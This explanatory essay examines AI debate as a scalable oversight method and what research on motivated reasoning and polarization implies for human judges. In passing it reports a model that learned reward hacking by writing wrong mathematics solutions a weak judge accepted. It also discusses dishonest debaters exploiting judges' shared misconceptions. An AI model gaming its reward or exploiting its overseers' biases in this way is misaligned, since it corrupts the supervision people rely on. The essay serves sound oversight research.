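# Motivated reasoning in human judges of AI debate, and what research on like-minded online groups says about it

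## What is AI debate, and why would a judge's existing views matter?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, usually a person who knows less about the subject than they do, reads the exchange and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train systems more capable than the people training them.

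Such a method is needed because of how developers train AI models today. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, developers build a second model that predicts those scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell, just by reading it, whether or how it will run. Those judges can still score the code, but they end up rewarding code that looks right. Methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided are called scalable oversight, and debate is one of them.

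*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several reasons why people fall short as supervisors. Some questions require expertise the judge lacks. For example, whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on both medicine and law. Others take more reasoning than a person can manage. People also have biases, which would remain even if they had all the knowledge and time they wanted. The paper presents debate as a way around the limits of a judge who could not reach the answer alone but can follow an argument about it. The judge only has to decide the point on which two well-informed opponents disagree, rather than survey the whole subject.

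### One debate, step by step

Suppose the question is which city lies further north, Rome or New York, and the judge has no map and has never looked it up. (It is Rome, by a little over one degree of latitude.)

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. In the 2018 version of the game, they choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In most experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, so that they can count how often the right one wins. Here one debater argues for Rome and the other for New York.

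The debaters then argue in rounds. The New York debater points out that New York gets snow most winters while Rome has palm trees, and that colder places lie nearer the pole. The Rome debater answers that climate is a poor guide to latitude, because the sea keeps Rome's winters mild, and that Rome is at nearly 42 degrees north while New York is under 41. In the next round, the New York debater disputes these figures. The Rome debater replies that the line of latitude through Rome meets the American coast at Cape Cod, in Massachusetts, which is north of New York City. The judge can compare this with what they already know. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses.

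The verdict then serves as a training reward, and the training algorithm makes moves that earned more reward more likely in future. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses, and each tries to maximize its own chance of winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model solve a mathematics problem, another copy criticise the solution, and a weaker AI model judge the result eight times. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Without the critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

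Human judges are too slow and expensive to decide every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues suggest having them decide some and training a model to predict their verdicts on the rest. This model would presumably learn the judges' mistakes as well as their good judgment. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, and if training has worked, it could have defended that answer.

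### The hypothesis that lying is harder

All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly. They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

An example from mathematics shows why somement might believe it. Suppose a debater gives a false figure for how many prime numbers there are below one million. The judge doesn't have to check every number, because the opponent can demand separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the counts must also be false. The opponent picks out a false one, and the debater has to split that half in the same way. After at most twenty splits, the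 two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge can settle the dispute by testing whether that number is prime.

The general result comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. It models the human judge as a quick, reliable procedure H that takes a question q and the debaters' moves and outputs 1 if the first debater wins. With one move each, the first debater can win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning that some opening x wins against every reply y. Longer debates alternate "there is" and "for every" more times, and each alternation widens the range of questions debate can settle. A quick judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, which can be solved quickly. If a single adviser gives the judge answers to check, it can answer questions in the class NP. With perfect play and a number of turns that can grow with the size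 of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to get that far.

It is an analogy partly because H never misjudges, whereas human judges do, so the 2018 hypothesis is about judges as much as about debaters. A debater is rewarded for refuting a lie only if the judge accepts the refutation. The Rome debater can be right on every point and still lose if the judge is sure that snow means north. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write in *Confirmation Bias* that for debate to work, truthful arguments need a systematic advantage in convincing the judge.

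Irving and colleagues recognize this difficulty and ask whether any reply could change the judge's mind if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. They also point out that a debate follows one line of argument to the point in dispute, and may rely along the way on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Neither debater has a reason to argue for those premises, so a judge who thinks one of them is false may reject a sound argument without hearing the case for that premise.

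### Consultancy and the early experiments with people

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this baseline, in which the judge sees the same two answers but talks to a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The judge does not know whether the adviser is arguing for the right answer, and can only ask questions.

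Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, where one person also faces one expert who may not be telling the truth. A judge who always trusts the consultant will be right 50% of the time, so anything above that reflects some ability to tell honest advice from dishonest advice. The consultant writes twice as much per round as each debater, so judges in both conditions read the same amount of argument. The remaining difference is that only debate has an opponent. If judges do better in debate, it is probably because each debater has an incentive to point out what the other got wrong or left out.

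The early experiments with human judges nearly all used reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story. Short quotations from the story improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments for each answer did not improve it further. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added written rebuttals, which didn't help either. Michael and colleagues then withheld the story from judges and let the debaters, most of them student competitive debaters, reveal short verified quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, but there was no such difference when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In *Debating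 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a clear difference with AI debaters. Judges were right 88% of the time in debate, 78% in consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

These judges had no stake in the answers. The two later experiments used public-domain science fiction stories, and few people would have strong feelings about what happened in them. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with between 45% and 55% confidence in either answer. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the arguments, but it excluded strong opinions, a limitation that Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Of the human debates that judges got wrong, 29% involved a dishonest debater who played to a false intuition of the judge's, so people can evidently bring misleading expectations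 even to a story they have never read. Experimenters began only later to record what judges believed about real subjects before showing them a debate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### Judges who already have a view

Research on online political discussion gives a reason to worry about judges who already hold a view. A literature review from the Royal Society cautiously concludes, mostly from American research, that like-minded political content can strengthen the attitudes of people who already take a side, and that content from the other side can do the same. If judges respond similarly to the arguments in an AI debate, a debater may do better by appealing to their existing views than by being right.

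One part of the worry is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, not just an accurate one. *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), an early review of the evidence, concludes that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable justification for it. Debate may weaken this limit because each side gives the judge a ready-made justification.

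Confirmation bias doesn't require such a wish. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, describes it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that are partial to a belief, expectation or hypothesis one already has. The judge who thinks New York is further north probably doesn't care whether it is, yet may still find the point about snow more convincing than the point about Cape Cod. If that judge had bet on New York, or had spent a week telling colleagues that the answer was obvious, they would have a motive as well. The distinction matters because paying judges for accuracy, for example, might weaken a motive but do little about an expectation that the judge has never noticed.

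Either tendency can produce systematic error, meaning that many judges err in the same direction. Random errors are less of a problem because they cancel out. If 101 judges vote separately and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each judge's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding more judges will lower that further. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction between noise in human answers, which a debate protocol can handle by sampling enough of them, and systematic errors, which require the protocol to find different questions to ask.

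Debaters can also exploit a judge's predictable errors. Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by debaters who could see the whole image. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% on randomly chosen pixels. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on a few confusions, such as passing off a 4 as a 9 or a 5 as an 8. Debaters could exploit a political or scientific misconception shared by human judges in the same way, though an experiment with digits cannot establish that.

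It is uncertain how much of this carries over from online politics. A debate always includes the opposing case, at equal length, from a debater rewarded for making it well, whereas someone scrolling through political posts may never see a competent version of the other side. This difference may matter less than it seems, since the Royal Society's review reports that opposing content can also harden partisans' views. Similarly, Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, found that hostile contact between camps was a large part of Twitter debates over a Dutch cultural controversy.

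The other difference is that a judge usually works alone, with no friends to agree with and no audience to impress. If opinions harden online mainly because of who people talk to, a judge working alone may avoid most of that effect, but working alone will not help much if the cause is how each person weighs an argument.

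## How do existing views change the way people weigh arguments?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people reading alone weigh arguments on topics they already have views about. People rate an argument more highly when they agree with its conclusion, and this finding is well established. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether it is always a mistake.

### Wanting the truth and wanting an answer

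In *The case for motivated reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguishes between accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. A debate judge should have only an accuracy goal, but many people have both at once.

Accuracy goals make people think harder. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments to others considered more possibilities and relied less on first impressions. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their judgments, had no effect. This suggests that an accuracy goal changes how people read, so instructions to a debate judge should come before the transcript. But extra effort helps only people who know a better way to reason about the problem. Incentives to be accurate did little to reduce hindsight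 bias, for example.

Directional goals work partly through memory. Someone who wants to believe that they will do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, without noticing that their search was one-sided. They feel objective because they have built a case that they think would convince a neutral observer. Because people need such a case, they can be biased and still respond to the quality of an argument. In a study that Kunda ran with B. R. Sherman, people read a detailed account of research on caffeine and a serious disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result rated the methods as less sound than other readers did, but still recognized which parts were stronger. Evidence that debate judges prefer good arguments to bad ones therefore does not show that the judges are unbiased.

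### The same evidence, read from opposite sides

The best-known experiment on this subject is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who gave Stanford students two made-up studies of capital punishment. They surveyed 151 students and selected 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Every student read about one study finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. They varied which research method went with which result, so neither side could prefer a study only because its method was better. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe this procedure and report a replication.

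For each study, students first saw a card with the result and then a card with the methods and some criticisms of them. The students rated how well the researchers had carried out the study, from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 and the other study −1.6. Opponents gave the two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

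When the two groups had seen only a result, both shifted their views in the direction it supported, though by different amounts. Their views diverged after they read the methods and criticisms, which gave each group reasons to dismiss the result it disliked. This fits Kunda's view and is a little worrying for debate, since a debate transcript consists largely of criticisms.

When the experiment was repeated online with 118 people, the ratings were lopsided in almost the same way. But Guess and Coppock, who ran the repeat, do not accept the claim that mixed evidence pushed the two sides apart. The original experiment had no control group and relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed. When they randomly assigned people to different mixtures of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao similarly concluded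 in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

People treat real political arguments much as they treat made-up studies. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. The students rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. The arguments came from political parties and groups such as the National Rifle Association, and Taber and Lodge edited them to be similar in length and complexity. They asked the students to set their feelings aside and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

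Students still rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Taber and Lodge estimate that the balance of ratings shifted by 33% to 47% of the scale between a policy's firmest opponents and its firmest supporters, depending on the issue and the experiment. In most comparisons, students with weak views or little political knowledge showed no clear bias. The role of knowledge is disputed, and *Bayesian or biased?* reports that more analytic people came closer to an unbiased benchmark. The instructions to be fair did not remove the bias, and because every student received them, we cannot tell from the experiments whether they reduced it.

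Taber and Lodge also recorded how long the students spent on each argument. Those with strong views or more knowledge spent roughly four to seven seconds (25% to 50%) longer on arguments against their own side. When students listed their thoughts, they wrote more about the arguments they disagreed with, and almost all of it was critical. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had also found that people spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, tried more often to refute them, and rated them lower. A biased judge may therefore read the opposing debater's arguments closely, but mostly to look for faults.

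In another task, students could choose which arguments to read, knowing only which organization each came from. The more knowledgeable students chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. A debate judge must read both cases, but that alone does not make people scrutinize them equally.

### Belief against quality

Taber and Lodge deliberately used arguments of similar strength, so their experiments can't show how much a reader's beliefs matter compared with the quality of the argument. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured both in a *Cognition* paper, which Hedrih (2025) describes in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Participants said how much they agreed with eight political claims and rated arguments about them. The good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, while the bad ones restated the claim or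 appealed to authority, popularity or tradition.

Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but whether they agreed with an argument affected their rating about three times as much as whether it was good. The result was the same when they rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, so it wasn't just because the experimenters had reminded them of their opinions. In a third experiment, some arguments were self-contradictory. Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote a left-wing and a right-wing version of each, using essentially the same sentences in a different order and changing the conclusion. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

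*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in ratings of arguments about immigration, in two experiments with 840 British adults. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models acting as judges also confuse agreement with quality, even when told to judge only the rhetoric.

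The figure of three depends on how bad the bad arguments were and how strongly the participants felt, so it may not hold for debates between capable AI systems, where the gap in quality between arguments could be larger or smaller. Participants also rated arguments without hearing an opponent's reply. A judge might do better when a good argument appears next to a bad one and a debater points out what is wrong with the bad one.

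### When does a bias change the verdict?

A lower rating for the true side matters only if it makes the judge pick the false answer. We can use a small model to see when this happens. Suppose a judge starts out 60% confident in the false answer, which gives it odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each debater then makes one argument. The strength of an argument is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the argument would be if its side were right than if its side were wrong. The false side's argument has a ratio of 2, and the true side's has a ratio of 8.

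An even-handed judge multiplies the odds by 2 and divides them by 8:

1.5 × 2 ÷ 8 = 0.375

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Here, that is 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 27%, so the judge picks the true answer.

Now suppose the judge gives uncongenial evidence, meaning evidence against the view they started with, only half its weight. It is easiest to see what this means in logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition and let each argument count as an amount to add or subtract. With w as the weight on uncongenial evidence, the judge's final log-odds on the false answer are:

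ln 1.5 + ln 2 − w × ln 8

With w = 1, the sum is 0.405 + 0.693 − 2.079 = −0.981, which gives the same 27% as before. With w = 0.5, it is 0.405 + 0.693 − 1.040 = 0.059. This gives odds of 1.06, or a probability of about 51%, so the judge picks the false answer. Halving the logarithm takes the square root of the ratio, so the true side's ratio of 8 counts as only 2.8. The true side would need a ratio above 9 to win over this judge, compared with 3 for an even-handed one.

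The starting belief makes a large difference too. With the same two arguments, the judge's confidence in the false answer would change as follows:

| Before the debate | After, weighing evenly | After, halving uncongenial evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 51% |
| 70% | 37% | 62% |
| 80% | 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 69% | 86% |

In every row, even the biased judge becomes less confident in the false answer. A judge can give the wrong verdict by changing their mind too little, even if their view doesn't harden. So the dispute about whether mixed evidence makes people more extreme matters less for debate than it first appears.

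A longer debate might help. If both sides made a second, independent argument as strong as their first, the judge who began at 60% and halves the weight of uncongenial evidence would fall to 43% and choose correctly. But if the judge gives uncongenial evidence less than a third of its weight, the true side's 8 counts for less than the false side's 2, and each further round moves the judge toward the false answer.

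Nobody has measured w for debate judges, but a discount of this size is not absurd. In *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, Lefebvre, Deroy and Bahrami (2024) simulated people who learn at a rate of 0.3 from information that confirms a choice and 0.1 from information that goes against it. They based these rates on how people behaved in reward-learning experiments. Learning which option gives more reward is quite different from weighing an argument, so these rates are at most a rough guide.

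### Could the discount be reasonable?

An engineer who reads a fluent proof that a machine produces more energy than it uses should assume that the proof contains a mistake, even before finding it. Using existing knowledge to judge an argument in this way is usually sensible. Bayesian accounts of reasoning, which treat beliefs as probabilities to be revised in light of new evidence, allow for this. On these accounts, a reader who gives a lower rating to an argument they disagree with is not necessarily irrational.

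The worked example can also include a judge who suspects a debater. Suppose the true side's argument has an 80% chance of appearing if its answer is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong, which gives the ratio of 8. If the judge thinks there is a 22% chance that the debater would produce such an argument regardless of the truth, the ratio falls to 2.8, the same as if the judge had halved the argument's weight. A judge might well suspect this, since researchers often assign AI debaters a side. But a fair judge would apply the suspicion to both debaters. If the false side's argument had an 80% chance of appearing if its answer was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong, the same suspicion would reduce its ratio from 2 to 1.6. The judge would then give the false answer a 46% chance of being right and choose correctly. To justify discounting only one side, the judge needs some reason to trust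 that debater less.

People sometimes have good reasons to weigh the same evidence differently. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows how two rational people could have moved apart in the capital punishment experiment. Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. Bob is only 20% sure that it does, but thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

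Alice and Bob then read two studies that contradict each other, which is more likely to happen if the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts deny deterrence, so evidence that they are wrong makes her more confident that deterrence is real. Given these numbers, her confidence rises from 80% to about 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to about 12%. Neither has made a reasoning error. Jern and colleagues claim only that the results cannot rule out that the Stanford students thought this way, not that they did.

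This defense has a limit. As Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, a standard Bayesian's present belief must equal their best estimate of their future belief. A judge who is 60% confident can expect to end at 80% half the time and at 40% the other half. If they expect to end at 70% whatever the debaters say, they should already be at 70%. So if someone can predict that a balanced exchange will strengthen their view, standard Bayesian reasoning cannot explain it. (In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable polarization can still be rational, but to do so he has to reject the standard assumptions.)

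The limit is especially relevant to AI debate. Alice learns something from the fact that the two studies disagree, but a debate judge knows in advance that the debaters will disagree. Only what the debaters say, and not the disagreement itself, can justify the judge becoming more confident.

### Telling a motive from a prior belief

Most of these experiments cannot show whether people discount an argument because they dislike its conclusion or because they find it improbable. An opponent of the death penalty, for example, probably both expects and hopes that it does not deter murder. Kunda acknowledges that the study by Lord, Ross and Lepper has this problem. Ditto (2019), replying to critics of a meta-analysis of political bias, says that it used the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation based on prior beliefs. Merola is less satisfied, and argues in *What Shapes Political Information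 Processing?* that a proper test must manipulate the motive experimentally, which nobody has yet done cleanly.

One way to separate the effect of motives from that of prior beliefs is to compare people who have similar beliefs but different stakes. In an earlier study, Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Men showed no such difference, though they presumably had much the same beliefs about caffeine. This suggests a motive, but the women chose how much caffeine to drink, so those who drank a lot may have differed from the others in other ways.

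Another way to test for motivated reasoning is to give people information that should not change their minds. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) gave about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime and climate change. For each question, they chose a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to estimate which. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, the message gave them no evidence about whether the source was right. A Bayesian would therefore trust both messages equally, whatever their prior belief.

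In Thaler's study, participants thought a message favorable to their own party was 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source. He found this bias on eight of nine political topics, and again in a second sample a year later. In his model, a person judges the log-odds of a conclusion by adding terms for their prior belief, the evidence, and how much they want the conclusion to be true, so the motive acts like an extra piece of evidence.

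This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the effect is moderate. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of 9 points is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. With a motive of that size, the even-handed judge in the worked example would finish at about 35% instead of 27% and still pick the true answer. The verdict would change only in closer debates. People's existing beliefs may therefore explain much of the far larger effects in other experiments, though the difference may also arise because Thaler's short messages provoke less feeling than a real argument.

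Researchers could run a similar test with debate judges. They could record each judge's initial confidence, then randomly assign each judge a bet on one of the two answers, while paying everyone for an accurate verdict. If judges who started with the same confidence reached different verdicts depending on their bet, the motive created by the bet would be responsible. If verdicts depended only on initial confidence, the test would show no sign of motivated reasoning.

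The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't affect the verdict. A judge with a mistaken prior belief and no stake in the answer needs stronger evidence or a reason to doubt that belief. In the table, the judge who began at 90% weighed both arguments perfectly and still finished at 69% in favor of the false answer. The Bayesian defense shows that such a judge may have reasoned well from what they believed, but debate requires a correct verdict. If the verdict is used for training, the debater who argued for the false answer earns the same reward whether the judge wanted that answer or merely expected it.

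## Does discussion with like-minded people online strengthen existing views?

Discussing politics with people who already agree often strengthens a person's views, at least in small groups. It is much less clear whether social media has the same effect, because most activity there isn't group discussion, and much of it is unfriendly.

The answer also depends on whether "strengthen" means making a view more extreme or more certain. Someone who wants slightly stricter gun laws becomes more extreme if they come to want far stricter ones, and more certain if they still want slightly stricter ones but lose all doubt. Neither change necessarily makes their view less accurate, and on many policy questions it is hard to say what an accurate view would be. A debate judge has to get the answer right, so studies of extremity or certainty are only indirectly relevant to judging.

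Commentators often call a like-minded online group an echo chamber. Cooper, Fahey and Jones (2025) report in *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers* that researchers have not agreed on a definition of the term. Some define an echo chamber as a group of like-minded people, some as a group whose members interact mostly with each other, and some as a group in which beliefs grow stronger. A group can meet one definition without meeting another. For example, members of a forum could talk only to each other for years without anyone's beliefs changing.

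### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Group polarization occurs when discussion moves a group to a more extreme form of the view its members already leaned toward. For example, six people who mildly favor a carbon tax might discuss it for half an hour and leave strongly in favor. *Partisan underestimation of the polarizing influence of group discussion* (2016) reports two experiments in which groups of four to six like-minded people discussed political topics and became more extreme. Participants misremembered their earlier attitudes as more extreme than they had been, so they underestimated how far they had moved. Researchers who want to know whether a debate hardened a judge's view should therefore record that view beforehand rather than rely on the judge's memory.

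*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) describes informational influence and social comparison as the classic explanations for group polarization.

Informational influence means that members learn arguments from each other, and in a like-minded group most of those arguments favor the same side. Suppose five people start with even odds on some question. Each then learns one argument for an answer, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and one against it, with a ratio of 2. Each now has odds of 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5, which is 60% confidence. If all ten arguments are different and independent, and the group shares every one of them, each member ends up with these odds:

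(3 ÷ 2)⁵ ≈ 7.6, or 88% confidence

If members mention only the arguments in favor, each of them has five arguments for the answer and still just their own one against it:

3⁵ ÷ 2 = 121.5, or more than 99% confidence

The rise from 60% to 88% is reasonable because the group has more evidence than any one member had. The rest of the rise comes from leaving out the other side's arguments. If all five members had arrived with the same two arguments, they would have learned nothing from each other and should have stayed at 60%.

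Like-minded groups tend to leave out the other side. *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* compared 422 discussions whose participants had first rated their views on a moral scale. Members voiced both sides in 28% of discussions when their initial ratings were alike and in 65% when the ratings differed, so even mixed groups often heard only one side.

Social comparison can strengthen people's views even when they hear no new arguments. People want the group to think well of them, and they judge their own position by where others stand. Someone who considered themselves a keen supporter of the carbon tax may discover that everyone else is keener, and take a stronger position to keep up.

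Brauer and colleagues proposed that repeatedly stating a view also makes people hold it more strongly, and their two studies supported this. Repetition could affect even a judge who works alone, if the judge has to announce a provisional verdict after every round.

Even if agreement strengthens attitudes, disagreement may not weaken them. Levendusky, Druckman and McLain (2016) studied disagreement in small groups. Robison (2018) used a larger, representative sample, covering many political issues and several measures of disagreement among the people with whom respondents talked politics, and found little sign that people in disagreeing networks held their attitudes less strongly. This may be partly because people with firm views are more willing to put up with argument, and so more likely to end up in such networks.

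Group discussion does not always lead to polarization. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* describes polarization as the typical finding in small-group research, but reports that people seated at random at town-hall tables persuaded each other instead. *Deliberative Distortions?* found no routine or strong polarization in 21 Deliberative Polls, which are organized public discussions of policy.

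### Contradiction may harden views too

In a Norwegian study, *Echo chamber and trench warfare dynamics in online debates* (Karlsen, Steen-Johnsen and colleagues, 2017), respondents to an online survey said that they did discuss with people who held opposite views. Survey experiments then compared arguments that confirmed a person's opinion, arguments that contradicted it, and neutral arguments that gave both sides. Confirming and contradicting arguments reinforced attitudes to a similar degree, while two-sided arguments reinforced them less. This suggests that echo chambers may not harden views only through repetition, so hearing an opposing debater may not protect a judge from the same effect.

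Karlsen and colleagues use the term "trench warfare" for what happens when contradicting people strengthens their existing views. This is a more serious problem for AI debate than echo chambers are. A designer can make sure the judge hears both sides, but cannot remove contradiction, because that is how debate is supposed to work.

The claim that contradiction reinforces a judge's view is also stronger than the claim that people discount arguments they dislike. In the previous section's worked example, a judge who gave uncongenial evidence half its weight still became less confident in the false answer. For contradiction to reinforce the judge's view, the weight w must be below zero. With w = −0.1, the judge who started at 60% would finish about 79% confident in the false answer. A better argument from the honest debater would raise that figure further, so debate cannot work with such a judge.

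Judges like this are probably rare, since Guess and Coppock found no such backlash over the death penalty. Reinforcement may also affect how certain people are more than how extreme their views are. Someone who hears an objection and thinks they can answer it may reasonably become more certain without changing their position. For debate between capable AI systems, it matters more whether people would also become more certain after hearing an objection they could not answer.

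The result for two-sided arguments is more encouraging, but a debate may not count as a two-sided argument. Although the judge sees both sides, each comes from an advocate, so a transcript may affect the judge more like a confirming argument followed by a contradicting one than like a balanced summary. Researchers could test this by giving some judges a debate and others a neutral summary of the same points, then comparing how much each group's confidence changed.

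### Reading the other side and answering it

People tend to choose reading material they agree with, as the more knowledgeable students did in Taber and Lodge's experiments. In *Online Interaction Turns the Congeniality Bias Into an Uncongeniality Bias* (2023), Buder, Zimmermann and Buttliere suspected that this preference reverses when people can reply. They tested this in three online experiments with 320 students in Germany, using comments about alternative medicine.

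In one experiment, 96 students read 24 comments, half in favor of alternative medicine and half against, and chose which ones to reply to. They replied to about a quarter. The further a comment was from their own view, the more likely they were to reply, and the more they tended to disagree with it in their reply. In another experiment, with 118 students, researchers asked some how much they wanted to read more about each comment and others how much they wanted to reply to it. Students asked about reading preferred comments they agreed with, while those asked about replying preferred comments they disagreed with. Across these two experiments and a third, the preference for replying to opponents was small (0.16 standard deviations).

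Readers and repliers both finished with much the same attitudes they had started with, so wanting to argue did not by itself make them more extreme. In the last experiment, Buder and colleagues varied the mix of comments. Students who saw a balanced set, with six comments on each side, did not become more extreme on average. Students who saw nine comments on their own side and three on the other moved 0.26 points further from the middle of a nine-point scale than the balanced group did, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). When nine of the twelve comments opposed the students' views, the change in their attitudes did not clearly differ from the balanced group's.

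This is weak evidence that a friendly discussion strengthens views. The main analysis included only 106 students, after a poorly specified check had excluded 57, though the results were similar when the researchers put those students back in. Both lopsided sets also contained nine comments against alternative medicine, so the students with a friendly audience were all opponents of it, and the students with a hostile audience were all supporters. The students' existing beliefs, as well as the audience, could therefore explain the difference. It is also unclear whether the strengthening was bad, because alternative medicine lacks strong support from clinical trials, and a skeptic who became more skeptical may have moved closer to the truth.

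The balanced condition most resembles a debate, and its null result is mildly reassuring. But it included only 47 students, and the data are compatible with an average shift of up to about 0.2 points toward the extremes.

People on real forums also respond to opponents. Oswald and Bright (2021), in *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, analyzed more than 50,000 posts on a Reddit forum for climate change skeptics. Posts that supported the scientific consensus received lower vote scores but more comments. Oswald and Bright had predicted that users who engaged with such posts would be more likely to leave the forum, but those users were more likely to return. The study measured activity rather than belief, so it doesn't show whether anyone became more skeptical, but it does show that opposing views can reach a like-minded group and keep it active. Keuchenius and colleagues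 criticize earlier research on echo chambers for not distinguishing hostile interactions from friendly ones. Researchers who count every reply as contact could mistake a quarrel for an open exchange of views.

A judge who only reads the debate is more like the readers in the experiment by Buder and colleagues. A judge who can question the debaters might direct most questions at the one they disagree with. This would help if the questions tested that debater's argument, but the other debater's argument would get less scrutiny.

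### Cutting like-minded content on Facebook

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment that tested the simple echo-chamber story. The researchers first measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw.

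The researchers then recruited 23,377 users. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, they moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources from the other side, called cross-cutting sources, supplied 27.9%, compared with 20.7% in the control group. Sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference.

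Surveys after the election measured eight outcomes, including ideological extremity, hostility between supporters of different parties, and belief in false claims. The change in the feed had no measurable effect on any of them. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 55th. They also looked for effects within subgroups, such as users with especially extreme politics, and found no significant effect in any of the 272 combinations of outcome and subgroup they checked.

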